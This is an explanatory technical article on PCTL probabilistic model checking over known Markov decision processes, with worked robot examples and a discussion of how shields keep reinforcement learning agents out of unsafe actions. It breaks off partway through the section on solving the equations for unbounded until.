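# PCTL model checking on a known Markov decision process: algorithms, running time and use in shielding reinforcement learning agents

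## Background: Markov models, reinforcement learning and shields

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system is to satisfy a requirement. Its inputs are a model, which lists the system's possible states and the probability of each move between them, and a formal statement of the requirement, for example that with probability at least 0.99 no collision happens in the next 20 steps. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a standard language for such statements. If the model gives every probability, a program can decide whether the statement is true, in time polynomial in the size of the model.

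PCTL model checking is now used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. Because some errors are dangerous, a component called a shield can block or replace the agent's actions when a check on a model shows they are too risky.

### Markov chains and labels

A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. The probabilities leaving a state, including the probability of staying in it, add up to 1. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state, which is called the Markov property. For example, in a weather model with two states, dry and wet, a dry day might be followed by another dry day with probability 0.8 and by a wet day with probability 0.2, whatever the weather was earlier. Because of this property, the probability of a run (a sequence of states)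 is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If today is dry, the probability that tomorrow is dry and the day after is wet is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

Requirements usually concern a property that many states share, such as "the robot is touching a wall". A label is a word attached to every state where such a property holds, and a state can carry several labels or none. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a small Pac-Man game as their example. Every state in which Pac-Man and the ghost share a position carries the label "ghost", and every state in which Pac-Man picks up the food carries "food". "Avoid the ghost" then means exactly that no state on the run carries the label "ghost".

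### Markov decision processes and the robot example

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent picks an action in each state, and the next state is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the state and the action. Formally, an MDP has a finite set of states S, an initial state, a nonempty set of actions A(s) for each state s, and a probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. For each s and a, these probabilities add up to 1 over all s′. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a Markov chain as the special case with exactly one action in every state, which leaves the agent no decisions to make.

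The robot example is an MDP with four states, in which a robot must get from a start position to a goal. It can take a slow detour, or a shortcut that leads onto a ledge, where it can proceed carefully or dash. Each row of the table gives the probabilities of the next state.

| State | Action | to start | to ledge | to goal | to fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | detour | 0.5 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
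| start | shortcut | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ledge | careful | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| ledge | dash | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| goal | stay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| fallen | stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The robot never leaves goal or fallen once it is there. Each state is labelled with its own name, and fallen is also labelled "unsafe". Even in a model this small, the table does not show at a glance how risky an action is. A careful step ends in a fall with probability 0.1, compared with 0.3 for a dash, but half the time a careful step leaves the robot on the ledge, where it has to take the risk again. The shortcut has no immediate risk, but it leads to the ledge, the only state where both actions are seriously dangerous.

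### How a policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain

A policy is a rule that picks actions. The simplest policies are memoryless and deterministic, meaning that they look only at the current state and always pick the same action there. In general, a policy may pick actions at random, and it may depend on the past. For example, a policy for the robot could take the detour on the first two attempts and the shortcut after that, so its action in state start would depend on the number of earlier attempts.

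Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, and what is left is a Markov chain. For a memoryless policy π that picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the probability of moving from s to s′ is an average over the actions:

Pπ(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′)

The robot's *mixed policy* shows the calculation. At start it chooses detour or shortcut with probability 0.5 each; at ledge it always chooses careful. From start, the robot stays where it is with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25, since only the detour can leave it there. It moves to ledge with probability 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, to goal with probability 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245, and to fallen with probability 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The row for ledge is simply the row for careful. The whole chain is:

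| From | to start | to ledge | to goal | to fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| ledge | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| goal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| fallen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under this policy the run start, ledge, ledge, fallen has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025.

A policy with memory also produces a Markov chain, but each state of the chain must include the relevant part of the past, because the original four states alone no longer determine the probabilities of the next state. For the policy "two detours, then the shortcut", three copies of start are enough, one for each attempt. An arbitrary policy may need a separate state for every history, which makes the chain infinite.

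### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, the agent usually does not know the MDP it acts in. At each step it observes the current state and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. The agent seeks a policy that maximizes the expected total reward, typically discounted so that a reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. It trains over many episodes, each a run from the initial state, and adjusts its policy as it observes the results.

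The agent has to try an action to find out what it does, which is called exploration. Exploitation means using the best action found so far. A common way to combine the two is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise follows what it has learned. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in its experiments.

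In the robot example, an agent that knows nothing of the table can learn only by dashing that a dash ends in a fall three times in ten, and a hundred trials lead to about thirty falls. These falls do little harm in a simulator, but they can damage a real robot. The danger continues after the agent has learned something. With ε = 0.1, an agent that already prefers the detour still picks the shortcut with probability 0.05 at every step it spends at start, because half of its random choices are the shortcut.

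One way to discourage unsafe actions is to punish them with negative rewards. But the agent has to be punished before it can learn from the punishment, and Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent that only exploits is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions. Another approach assigns a separate cost to bad events and limits the expected total cost, which is an average over runs. Goodall and colleagues point out that if the cost is also discounted, a policy can stay within the limit by delaying its violations far into the future. Shielding intervenes in the agent's actions without changing its objective.

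### Where the shield sits

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), presented at the AAAI conference in 2018, introduced shields for learning agents. It adapted an idea from research on reactive systems, which respond continually to outside inputs, and described two places where a shield can go.

A *pre-shield* computes the list of allowed actions in the current state before the agent decides, and the agent picks from that list. A *post-shield* checks the action the agent has picked and replaces it if it is unacceptable. Suppose a shield forbids the dash. On the ledge, a pre-shield would give the robot only one option, "careful". A post-shield would let the robot pick "dash" and then execute "careful" instead.

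Heck and colleagues show how to convert between pre-shields and post-shields. A pre-shield's list contains exactly the choices that the corresponding post-shield would leave unchanged. Converting a pre-shield into a post-shield also requires a rule for replacing forbidden choices. In practice, the difference is mostly one of engineering. Several popular learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a pre-shield simple to install. A post-shield works with almost anything, including a policy that no longer learns and has no information about the shield.

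When a shield replaces the agent's action, the agent may credit the reward to the wrong action. For example, if the agent picks dash but the shield executes careful, the agent learns something false about dashing if it credits the reward to dash. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend assigning the reward to the action that the shield executed. For the rejected action, Alshiekh and colleagues consider recording either a penalty or the same reward that the substitute earned. Under either rule, the final policy may still choose actions that the shield would reject, so the shield has to stay on after training.

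A shield need not stop the agent from learning well. If the shield follows a fixed rule, it and the MDP together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on MDPs in general also converges on this one. It converges to the best policy that the shield permits, which may yield less reward than the best policy without the shield.

### The original shield, which ruled out every violation

Alshiekh and colleagues construct a shield, without using probabilities, from a safety requirement and an abstraction, which is a coarse model of what the environment might do after each action. The construction treats the environment as the agent's opponent in a game. The opponent may choose any outcome that the abstraction permits, and the agent wins if the run never enters an unsafe state.

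A backward search solves the game. It starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state in which each available action gives the opponent some way into the set, until there are no more to add. From any state outside the final set, the agent can stay safe forever. The shield allows an action only if all of its possible outcomes lie outside the set. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no violation can occur as long as the abstraction is correct. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, in that it forbids an action only if, in some environment compatible with the abstraction, the action would create a nonzero probability of a violation no matter what the agent did later.

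One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, between 0 and 1 flow out, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres and bring the tank to its limit with the valve still open. The game used to compute the shield had 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

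The experiments were small, but their results favoured shielding. In a simulated driving task, the unshielded agent was still crashing into walls at the end of training, whereas the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. In a 9-by-9 grid with bombs, an unshielded agent that received large penalties for unsafe actions failed to reach the shielded agent's reward, which is some evidence that large penalties are a poor substitute for blocking unsafe actions. Könighofer and colleagues report similar results for a simulated delivery drone with a second drone nearby, which their shield treats as if it were trying to collide. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded agent, but the shielded agent reached that level in a fraction of the time and without a single violation.

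In many systems, no policy can meet this standard because every available action has some probability, however small, of leading to a violation. In the robot example, both actions at ledge can end in a fall, so the backward search adds ledge to the set. At start, the detour can end in a fall and the shortcut leads to ledge, so the search adds start too. The original shield would therefore have to forbid every action, including the detour, which has a risk of one in a hundred.

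Even where zero risk is attainable, it can reduce the agent's reward. In a second drone experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, wind had a 5 percent chance of displacing the drone at each step, and the shields capped the probability of a crash within 20 steps at 0, 0.03 or 0.05. The zero-risk shield sent the drone on the longest route, around the buildings. The other two let it fly between them at a slightly greater distance from the walls, and those agents learned faster and collected more reward than both the zero-risk agent and the unshielded one. They sometimes crashed during training, but less often with the lower cap. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) proposed a relative standard, the δ-shield, which blocks an action if its risk is too large compared with that of the safest action in the same state.

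### What "known" means

The original shield depends only on which outcomes are possible, but a shield that distinguishes a risk of 0.01 from a risk of 0.3 requires the transition probabilities. Here, an MDP is *known* if the transition probabilities relevant to safety are given in advance. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) call these probabilities the safety dynamics in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

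The safety model doesn't have to describe the whole task. In a Pac-Man game that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues test, it leaves out the coins because they affect the score but not the ghost. This still leaves more than 100,000 states. The rewards can also be unknown. A complete safety model gives the probability that each action ends badly, but the agent still has to learn which of the permitted actions earn rewards. The robot's table contains no rewards because they don't affect the probability of a fall. Its owner could reward speed one day and saving battery the next, and every fall probability would stay the same.

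Most shielding methods assume that the transition probabilities are known, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues concede is a strong assumption. In a typical reinforcement learning problem, these probabilities are unknown. Brorholt and colleagues assume only that the possible transitions are known and estimate the probabilities while the agent trains, so the first shields are based on very little data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that statistical errors in the estimated probabilities compromise the shield's guarantee.

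## What PCTL formulas say

Before a program can check a requirement such as "avoid falls", someone must specify how unlikely a fall must be, over how many steps, and whether the bound applies to every way of choosing actions or only to one. A PCTL formula includes the probability and the number of steps, and the definition of the logic determines which ways of choosing actions the bound applies to.

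PCTL is based on computation tree logic (CTL), which Clarke and Emerson published in 1981. A CTL formula can require that something happen on every possible run of a system, or on at least one. Hansson and Jonsson (1994) replaced "every" and "at least one" with bounds on the probability that it happens, and defined the resulting logic for Markov chains. *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems* (Bianco and de Alfaro, 1995) extended PCTL to systems that combine chance with choices, as MDPs do.

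### State formulas and path formulas

A state formula is true or false in a state, and a path formula is true or false of one run. The lecture slides of Katoen (2018), *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, give a grammar for each. State formulas Φ and path formulas φ have the following forms:

Φ ::= true | a | ¬Φ | Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ | P∼p(φ)

φ ::= X Φ | Φ₁ U Φ₂ | Φ₁ U≤n Φ₂

Here a is any label, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", n is a whole number, and ∼p is a bound such as ≥ 0.99 or < 0.05. "Or" (∨) and "implies" (→) need no separate rules because they can be defined using ¬ and ∧. The operator P always has a bound, which distinguishes it from the transition probabilities P(s, a, s′).

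For a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … the path formulas have these meanings:

- X Φ ("next") is true if Φ holds in s₁.
- Φ₁ U Φ₂ ("until") is true if Φ₂ holds in some state sₖ and Φ₁ holds in every state before it.
- Φ₁ U≤n Φ₂ ("bounded until") is true if the same holds for some k no larger than n.

"Until" is stricter in PCTL than in everyday English. The formula "waiting U bus" is false of a run on which no bus arrives, even if someone waits forever. It is true of any run on which the bus is already there in s₀, whether or not anyone is waiting.

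"Eventually Φ", written F Φ, is short for true U Φ: since "true" holds everywhere, only the arrival of Φ matters. "Always Φ", written G Φ, means that ¬Φ never occurs. Both have bounded versions, F≤n and G≤n. The grammar does not allow ¬ in front of a path formula, so "always" has to come in through the probability bound instead, as Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2011) explain in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*:

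P≥p(G Φ) = P≤1−p(F ¬Φ)

Avoiding a fall with probability at least 0.95, for example, is the same as falling with probability at most 0.05.

In PCTL, a path formula must appear inside a P operator, which turns it into a state formula. That state formula can be part of another path formula, so PCTL can nest one probability inside another.

### Satisfaction in a Markov chain

A label is true in the states that carry it, and ¬ and ∧ have their usual meanings. A state s satisfies P∼p(φ) if the runs that start in s and satisfy φ have a total probability that meets the bound ∼p.

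Infinitely many runs may satisfy a path formula, but Katoen shows that the set of these runs still has a well-defined probability. Whether a run satisfies "next" depends only on its first two states, and whether it satisfies "bounded until" with bound n depends only on its first n + 1 states. In a finite chain, a program can therefore compute either probability by adding the probabilities of finitely many beginnings. An unbounded "until" is true of a run if the bounded version is true for some n, so its probability is the limit of the bounded probabilities as n grows.

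Under its mixed policy, the robot picks detour or shortcut at random and is always careful on the ledge. Three sequences of states lead from start to a fall within two steps: start, fallen (probability 0.005); start, start, fallen (0.25 × 0.005 = 0.00125); and start, ledge, fallen (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). Their probabilities add up to 0.05625, so the robot avoids a fall for two steps with probability 0.94375. The state start therefore satisfies P≥0.9(G≤2 ¬unsafe) but not P≥0.95(G≤2 ¬unsafe). On the ledge, the probability of a fall within two steps is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, so both formulas are false there.

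Checking a PCTL formula on a given Markov chain is easy, but deciding whether any Markov chain exists that satisfies it is much harder. *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic are Highly Undecidable* (2025) proves that no program can do this for every PCTL formula. The problem is decidable in exponential time if the only bounds in the formula are "probability 1" and "probability above 0". A designer therefore has no general method for finding out whether a list of requirements contradict one another.

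### From English to formulas

The last three requirements in this table come from case studies that Forejt and colleagues cite.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| With probability at least 1−Δ, no unsafe state in the next n steps | P≥1−Δ(G≤n ¬unsafe) |
| With probability at least 0.9, the robot reaches the goal within 10 steps and avoids the ledge on the way | P≥0.9(¬ledge U≤10 goal) |
| The probability that both sensors are ever down together is below 0.05 | P<0.05(F (fail1 ∧ fail2)) |
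| The probability that component B fails before component A is below 0.4 | P<0.4(¬failA U failB) |
| If the system is down, then with probability 1 it reaches a state from which it has a better than 0.99 chance of staying up for 100 time units | ¬oper → P≥1(F P>0.99(G≤100 oper)) |

The formula in the top row matters most for shielding. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call it Δ-bounded safety. It covers the current state and the n states after it, and Δ is the risk allowed over that whole window, not per step. Any combination of labels can replace "¬unsafe", for example "no collision, and if the light is red, the car has stopped". They fix the agent's current policy, which gives a Markov chain on which they test the formula. The agent follows its own policy unless the formula fails, in which case a backup policy takes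 over. They allow Δ to be above 0 because a strict ban on violations can make the agent too cautious during training to find a good policy.

Choosing the horizon n takes as much care as choosing Δ. Suppose the robot at start takes the shortcut. With n = 1, the formula holds even for Δ = 0, because the shortcut leads to the ledge and the robot never falls on the way there. With n = 2, the probability of a fall is 0.1 if the robot is careful and 0.3 if it dashes.

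Nesting adds something that no single bound can express. Consider the requirement that, with probability at least 0.8, the robot never enters a state in which the very next step has more than a 5 percent chance of ending in a fall:

P≥0.8(G P≥0.95(X ¬unsafe))

Under the mixed policy, the inner formula holds at start, where the next step is safe with probability 0.995, and at goal. It fails on the ledge, where that probability is 0.9, and in fallen. Every run that touches the ledge therefore counts as bad under the outer formula, even if the robot gets across. A run is good only if the robot goes directly from start to goal, though it may wait at start first. At each step from start, the robot leaves with probability 0.75 and goes directly to goal with probability 0.245, so the total probability of the good runs is 0.245 / 0.75 ≈ 0.33. The requirement fails by a wide margin, although the robot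 has an 86 percent chance of never falling.

### Every policy, or some policy

On an MDP, the probability of a path formula depends on the policy. Under the standard definition, P∼p(φ) holds in a state only if the bound holds under every policy, including those that act at random or depend on the past. In Katoen's restatement, a lower bound such as P≥p(φ) holds if the lowest probability that any policy gives to φ is at least p, and an upper bound such as P≤p(φ) holds if the highest is at most p.

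This changes what negation means. On the ledge, careful makes the next step safe with probability 0.9 and dash with probability 0.7, and a policy that mixes the two gives a probability in between. With a threshold of 0.8, the four possible formulas evaluate as follows.

| Formula, on the ledge | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P≥0.8(X ¬unsafe) | every policy gives at least 0.8 | false, because of dash |
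| P<0.8(X ¬unsafe) | every policy gives less than 0.8 | false, because of careful |
| ¬P≥0.8(X ¬unsafe) | some policy gives less than 0.8 | true |
| ¬P<0.8(X ¬unsafe) | some policy gives at least 0.8 | true |

On a Markov chain, an event has one probability from a given state, so "not at least 0.8" means the same as "less than 0.8". On an MDP, the probability depends on the policy. "Not at least 0.8" is true if any policy gives a probability below 0.8, but "less than 0.8" is true only if every policy does. Simplifying an MDP formula by the rules for Markov chains can therefore give wrong answers.

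The standard reading suits a designer who wants a guarantee that holds whatever the agent does, but it is too strict for a shield. It classifies the ledge as unsafe because the robot could dash, even though the shield is there to stop the robot from dashing. A shield should instead check whether some policy is safe enough. As the bottom row of the table shows, the formula for "some policy achieves at least p" is ¬P<p(φ). In practice, the probability itself is often more useful. Forejt and colleagues describe an extension of PCTL, from the model checker PRISM, with queries such as Pmin=?(F≤n unsafe), which returns the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state within n steps. These queries cannot be nested, since they return a number and not a truth value.

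The trick with the negation breaks down when a formula contains several bounds, because each P ranges over policies separately. As *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (2020) puts it for the standard reading, every policy has to satisfy each bound independently. For "some policy" the consequence is awkward. On the ledge this formula is true:

¬P<0.9(X ¬unsafe) ∧ ¬P<0.7(X goal)

Choosing careful makes the left half of the formula true, and choosing dash makes the right half true. But no single policy achieves both, because a policy with a 0.9 chance of a safe next step must always choose careful, which reaches the goal on that step with probability only 0.4. The formula means that each aim is achievable on its own. Finding one policy that meets several bounds, or a nested bound, is a separate and harder problem.

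### Probability 1 is not certainty

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The probability of n tails in a row is 0.5ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the coin eventually lands heads with probability 1. PCTL's P≥1(F heads) is therefore true. CTL's "on every run, eventually heads" is false, because tails for ever is a possible run, in the sense that no single toss rules it out. Similarly, the careful robot on the ledge will reach the goal or fall with probability 1, but there is a run on which it stays on the ledge for ever.

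For "always", holding with probability 1 is the same as holding on every run. A run that violates "always safe" does so after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of possible steps has a probability above zero. So P≥1(G ¬unsafe) holds exactly when no run reaches an unsafe state, which is why the original shield of Alshiekh and colleagues could do without probabilities.

Katoen proves that CTL has no formula equivalent to P≥1(F a), using a random walk on an infinite row of states. Each step moves away from the first state with probability p and towards it otherwise. With p = 1/4 the walk returns to the first state with probability 1, and with p = 3/4 the probability of returning is less than 1. The possible moves are the same in both cases, and CTL formulas depend only on these, so no CTL formula can distinguish the two cases. The proof needs infinitely many states, because on a finite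 Markov chain a occurs with probability 1 exactly when, on every run, a stays reachable until it occurs, which depends only on the possible moves.

### A guarantee that is renewed at every step

Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.01 at each step and is never repaired. A working machine gets through the next 10 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, so the working state satisfies P≥0.9(G≤10 ¬failed), however long the machine has already run. But the probability of getting through the next 100 steps is only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, and the machine eventually fails with probability 1, so the working state also satisfies P≥1(F failed).

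These results are consistent because the bounded formula covers a window of only 10 steps, and each new check moves the window. Passing the check at every step of a long mission therefore does not bound the risk of the whole mission. Bounding the risk of a 100-step mission directly requires n = 100, and bounding it for all time requires the unbounded G, which this machine does not satisfy for any p above zero.

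It is tempting to write the renewed guarantee as a nested formula:

P≥1(G P≥0.9(G≤10 ¬failed))

This turns out to demand far more. The window of the inner formula includes the current state, so the inner formula is false once the machine has failed. Requiring it in every state that the run visits amounts to requiring that the machine never fail. The renewed guarantee needs an exception for states in which the failure has already happened:

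P≥1(G (¬failed → P≥0.9(G≤10 ¬failed)))

The working machine satisfies this version and not the shorter one.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) uses the same operators but describes single runs. Its formulas can combine "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" freely, and any probability bound applies to the whole formula. For example, "the robot keeps returning to its charger and never falls" is the LTL formula (G F charger) ∧ (G ¬unsafe), and we can require it to hold with probability at least 0.9. PCTL's grammar does not allow this, because each P can hold only one temporal operator. Splitting the requirement into two PCTL formulas with a bound of 0.9 each would be weaker, since different runs might fail each part, and both parts might hold together with a probability of only 0.8.

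Conversely, LTL cannot refer to the probability of future events from a state reached along the way. Suppose a fair coin flip decides at every step whether a system is operational (oper). The system will eventually stay operational for 100 steps in a row, so the LTL formula "eventually, operational for 100 steps" holds with probability 1. The nested PCTL formula P≥1(F P>0.99(G≤100 oper)) is false, because the system never reaches a state from which it has a more than 99% chance of staying operational for 100 steps. The PCTL formula is the right one for a reliability requirement.

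An LTL specification has a single probability bound, so the same policy must apply to the whole formula. In PCTL, each P is evaluated over all policies separately, and Forejt and colleagues warn that this can give nested formulas a subtle meaning on an MDP. A larger logic, PCTL*, allows both free combinations of temporal operators and nested probabilities. Bianco and de Alfaro gave algorithms for PCTL and PCTL* that run in time polynomial in the size of the system.

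## Checking a formula on a known Markov chain

In a Markov chain, a path formula has only one probability from each state. A program checks a PCTL formula by computing these probabilities and comparing them with the bounds in the formula.

Before a learned policy can be checked, a program has to build its chain. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how the tool COOL-MC does this for Storm, a widely used model checker. COOL-MC starts in the initial state, looks up the policy's action there, adds the states that this action can lead to, and repeats this for every state it adds. The chain therefore leaves out states that the policy never reaches. If the robot always took the detour, its chain would have only three states, because it would never reach the ledge. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*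 (2025) uses Storm on the chains of policies that pick actions at random. The robot's mixed policy also picks actions at random, and all the calculations below use its four-state chain.

### From a formula to sets of states

Consider this formula for the robot:

¬unsafe ∧ P≤0.65(F≤2 P>0.15(F unsafe))

A state is risky if, starting there, the robot has a more than 15 percent chance of ever falling. The formula is true in a state if the robot has not fallen and has at most a 65 percent chance of being in a risky state within two steps.

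The program first breaks the formula into its parse tree, which shows how the formula is built from smaller ones. At the root is ∧, with two branches. The left branch is ¬ applied to the label "unsafe". The right branch is P≤0.65(F≤2 …) applied to P>0.15(F …), which in turn applies to "unsafe". The program works from the leaves to the root. At each state formula Φ in the tree, it computes the set of all states that satisfy Φ, written Sat(Φ), from the sets it already has:

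- Sat(true) contains every state.
- Sat(a) contains the states that carry the label a.
- Sat(¬Φ) contains the states outside Sat(Φ).
- Sat(Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂) contains the states that are in both Sat(Φ₁) and Sat(Φ₂).
- Sat(P∼p(φ)) contains the states from which the probability of φ meets the bound ∼p.

Once the program has found the set of states that satisfy a subformula, it can give those states a new label and replace the subformula with that label. This works because whether a state formula is true in a state doesn't depend on how the run got there. Even for nested formulas, then, the program only has to compute the probabilities of X a, a U≤n b and a U b, where a and b are labels.

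The program computes each set for the whole chain, even if the user only asks about the initial state, because a formula higher in the tree may depend on the answer in any state. Finally, it checks whether the initial state is in the set for the root.

### Next

The probability of X Φ from a state s is the total probability of the transitions from s into Sat(Φ). If P is the chain's transition matrix and b is a column vector with a 1 for every state in Sat(Φ) and a 0 for every other state, then the product P·b contains the probability of X Φ from every state.

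Take the formula X (ledge ∨ fallen). With the states in the order start, ledge, goal, fallen, the column b is (0, 1, 0, 1), and the four rows give:

- start: 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.245 × 0 + 0.005 × 1 = 0.505
- ledge: 0 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6
- goal: 0
- fallen: 1

So P≤0.55(X (ledge ∨ fallen)) holds at start and at goal.

### Bounded until

The probability of Φ₁ U≤n Φ₂ is a sum over finitely many beginnings of runs, but their number can grow exponentially with n. The program avoids listing them by computing the probabilities for 0 steps, then 1 step, and so on up to n.

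It first sorts the states into three groups. States in Sat(Φ₂) are already satisfied, and their probability is 1 for every n. States that satisfy neither Φ₁ nor Φ₂ have already failed, and their probability is 0. The remaining states satisfy Φ₁ but not Φ₂, and they are undecided. With no steps left, an undecided state has probability 0. With n steps left, the run takes one step and then has n − 1 steps left, so the probability is an average over the next states:

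xₙ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · xₙ₋₁(s′), summed over all s′

Each of the n updates is one matrix-vector product. The matrix is P, except that a satisfied state leads only to itself and the row of a failed state contains only zeros. The first change is necessary because a run may leave Φ₂ after reaching it. In the weather model, the probability of at least one wet day in the two days after a dry one is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, whatever the weather does after the first wet day. With the unchanged matrix, the same calculation would instead give the probability that the second day is wet.

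For the robot, take F≤n fallen, which is short for true U≤n fallen. The state fallen is already satisfied. No state has failed, since "true" holds everywhere, so start, ledge and goal are undecided. The value of goal remains 0 because goal leads only to itself. On the ledge, the robot falls at the next step with probability 0.1 and stays where it is with probability 0.5:

- 1 step: 0.5 × 0 + 0.1 = 0.1
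- 2 steps: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.15
- 3 steps: 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.175

Each line for start uses the values of start and ledge for one step fewer:

- 1 step: 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.005 = 0.005
- 2 steps: 0.25 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.00125 + 0.05 + 0.005 = 0.05625
- 3 steps: 0.25 × 0.05625 + 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.005 = 0.0140625 + 0.075 + 0.005 = 0.0940625
- 4 steps: 0.25 × 0.0940625 + 0.5 × 0.175 + 0.005 = 0.023515625 + 0.0875 + 0.005 ≈ 0.116

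To check P≥0.9(G≤n ¬unsafe), the program subtracts each value from 1 and compares the result with 0.9.

| n | Fall within n steps, from start | Safe for n steps, from start | Is P≥0.9(G≤n ¬unsafe) true at start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.995 | yes |
| 2 | 0.05625 | 0.94375 | yes |
| 3 | 0.0940625 | 0.9059375 | yes |
| 4 | about 0.116 | about 0.884 | no |

On the ledge, the formula holds only for n = 1, where the probability of staying safe is exactly 0.9. For n = 2, the probability is 0.85.

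Computing the answer for n = 4 also gives the answers for every smaller n, which helps a designer who has not yet chosen a horizon. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, suggest plotting such probabilities over a range of horizons to spot trends. A query for the probability itself takes no extra work, since the program has to compute it anyway. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this probability for a fixed policy as a function of the current state and the number of steps.

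The "already failed" group matters when the formula restricts the route. The requirement P≥0.9(¬ledge U≤10 goal) from the previous section is that the robot reaches the goal within 10 steps and avoids the ledge on the way, with probability at least 0.9. The goal state is already satisfied and the ledge state has already failed, although the robot could still get from the ledge to the goal. From start, the values are 0.245 after one step, 0.25 × 0.245 + 0.245 = 0.30625 after two, and about 0.327 after ten, so the mixed policy falls far below the required 0.9.

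In this example, fallen counts as undecided because a fallen robot is not on the ledge. The program would multiply its row ten times and get 0 every time. To avoid this, Katoen suggests first searching the graph of possible transitions and moving every state that cannot reach the target into the failed group. His slides propose a matching shortcut for states that reach the target with probability 1, but it is valid only for the unbounded "until". For example, a careful robot on the ledge eventually reaches goal or fallen with probability 1, but it reaches one of them in a single step with probability only 0.5.

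### Unbounded until: the graph search

For Φ₁ U Φ₂ without a step limit, the program finds the states whose probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1 and solves equations for the others. It could keep increasing n instead, but in general it would never reach the exact probability.

The first search finds the states with probability 0. It starts with the set Sat(Φ₂) and repeatedly adds every state that satisfies Φ₁ and has a possible transition into the set. When no more states can be added, the set contains exactly the states from which a run has a positive probability of satisfying the formula. All other states have probability 0.

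The second search starts with those probability-0 states. It repeatedly adds every state that satisfies Φ₁ but not Φ₂ and has a possible transition into the set. Every added state has some chance of reaching a probability-0 state, so its own probability is below 1. The remaining states have probability exactly 1.

For the formula F fallen, the first search starts with fallen and adds start and ledge, since both can lead to a fall in one step. It cannot add goal, so goal has probability 0. The second search starts with goal and also adds start and ledge. It cannot add fallen, so fallen has probability 1. The probabilities for start and ledge are then found by solving the equations.

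The search can establish that a probability is exactly 1 while ignoring the size of the transition probabilities, because a run that visits a state infinitely often also takes, with probability 1, every possible transition out of that state infinitely often. Hölzl and Nipkow base their proof in *Verifying pCTL Model Checking* on this fact. In a finite chain, a run that reaches neither a probability-0 state nor Φ₂ would have to visit some states infinitely often without ever following a route from them to Φ₂, and this has probability 0.

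The argument fails for infinite chains, such as the random walk in the previous section. If the states form a continuum, as they would if the model recorded the robot's exact position, the sums also become integrals. *On the connections between PCTL and Dynamic Programming* (2009) points out that the relatively easy methods for finite chains do not carry over to a continuum of states.

Some formulas can be checked without arithmetic. To check P≥1(F (goal ∨ fallen)), the program runs the first search and finds that every state can reach goal or fallen. No state has probability 0, so the second search has no states to start from, and every state has probability 1. Computing the probability for increasing n instead would give 1 − 0.5ⁿ for the ledge, which is below 1 for every n.

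### Unbounded until: the equations

The probability x(s) of an undecided state is the average of the probabilities of its next states, as before, but now there is no step counter. Both sides of the equation therefore contain the same unknowns. For F fallen, with x(goal) = 0 and x(fallen) = 1, the equations are:

x(ledge) = 0.5 · x(ledge) + 0.1

x(start) = 0.25 · x(start) + 0.5 · x(ledge) + 0.005

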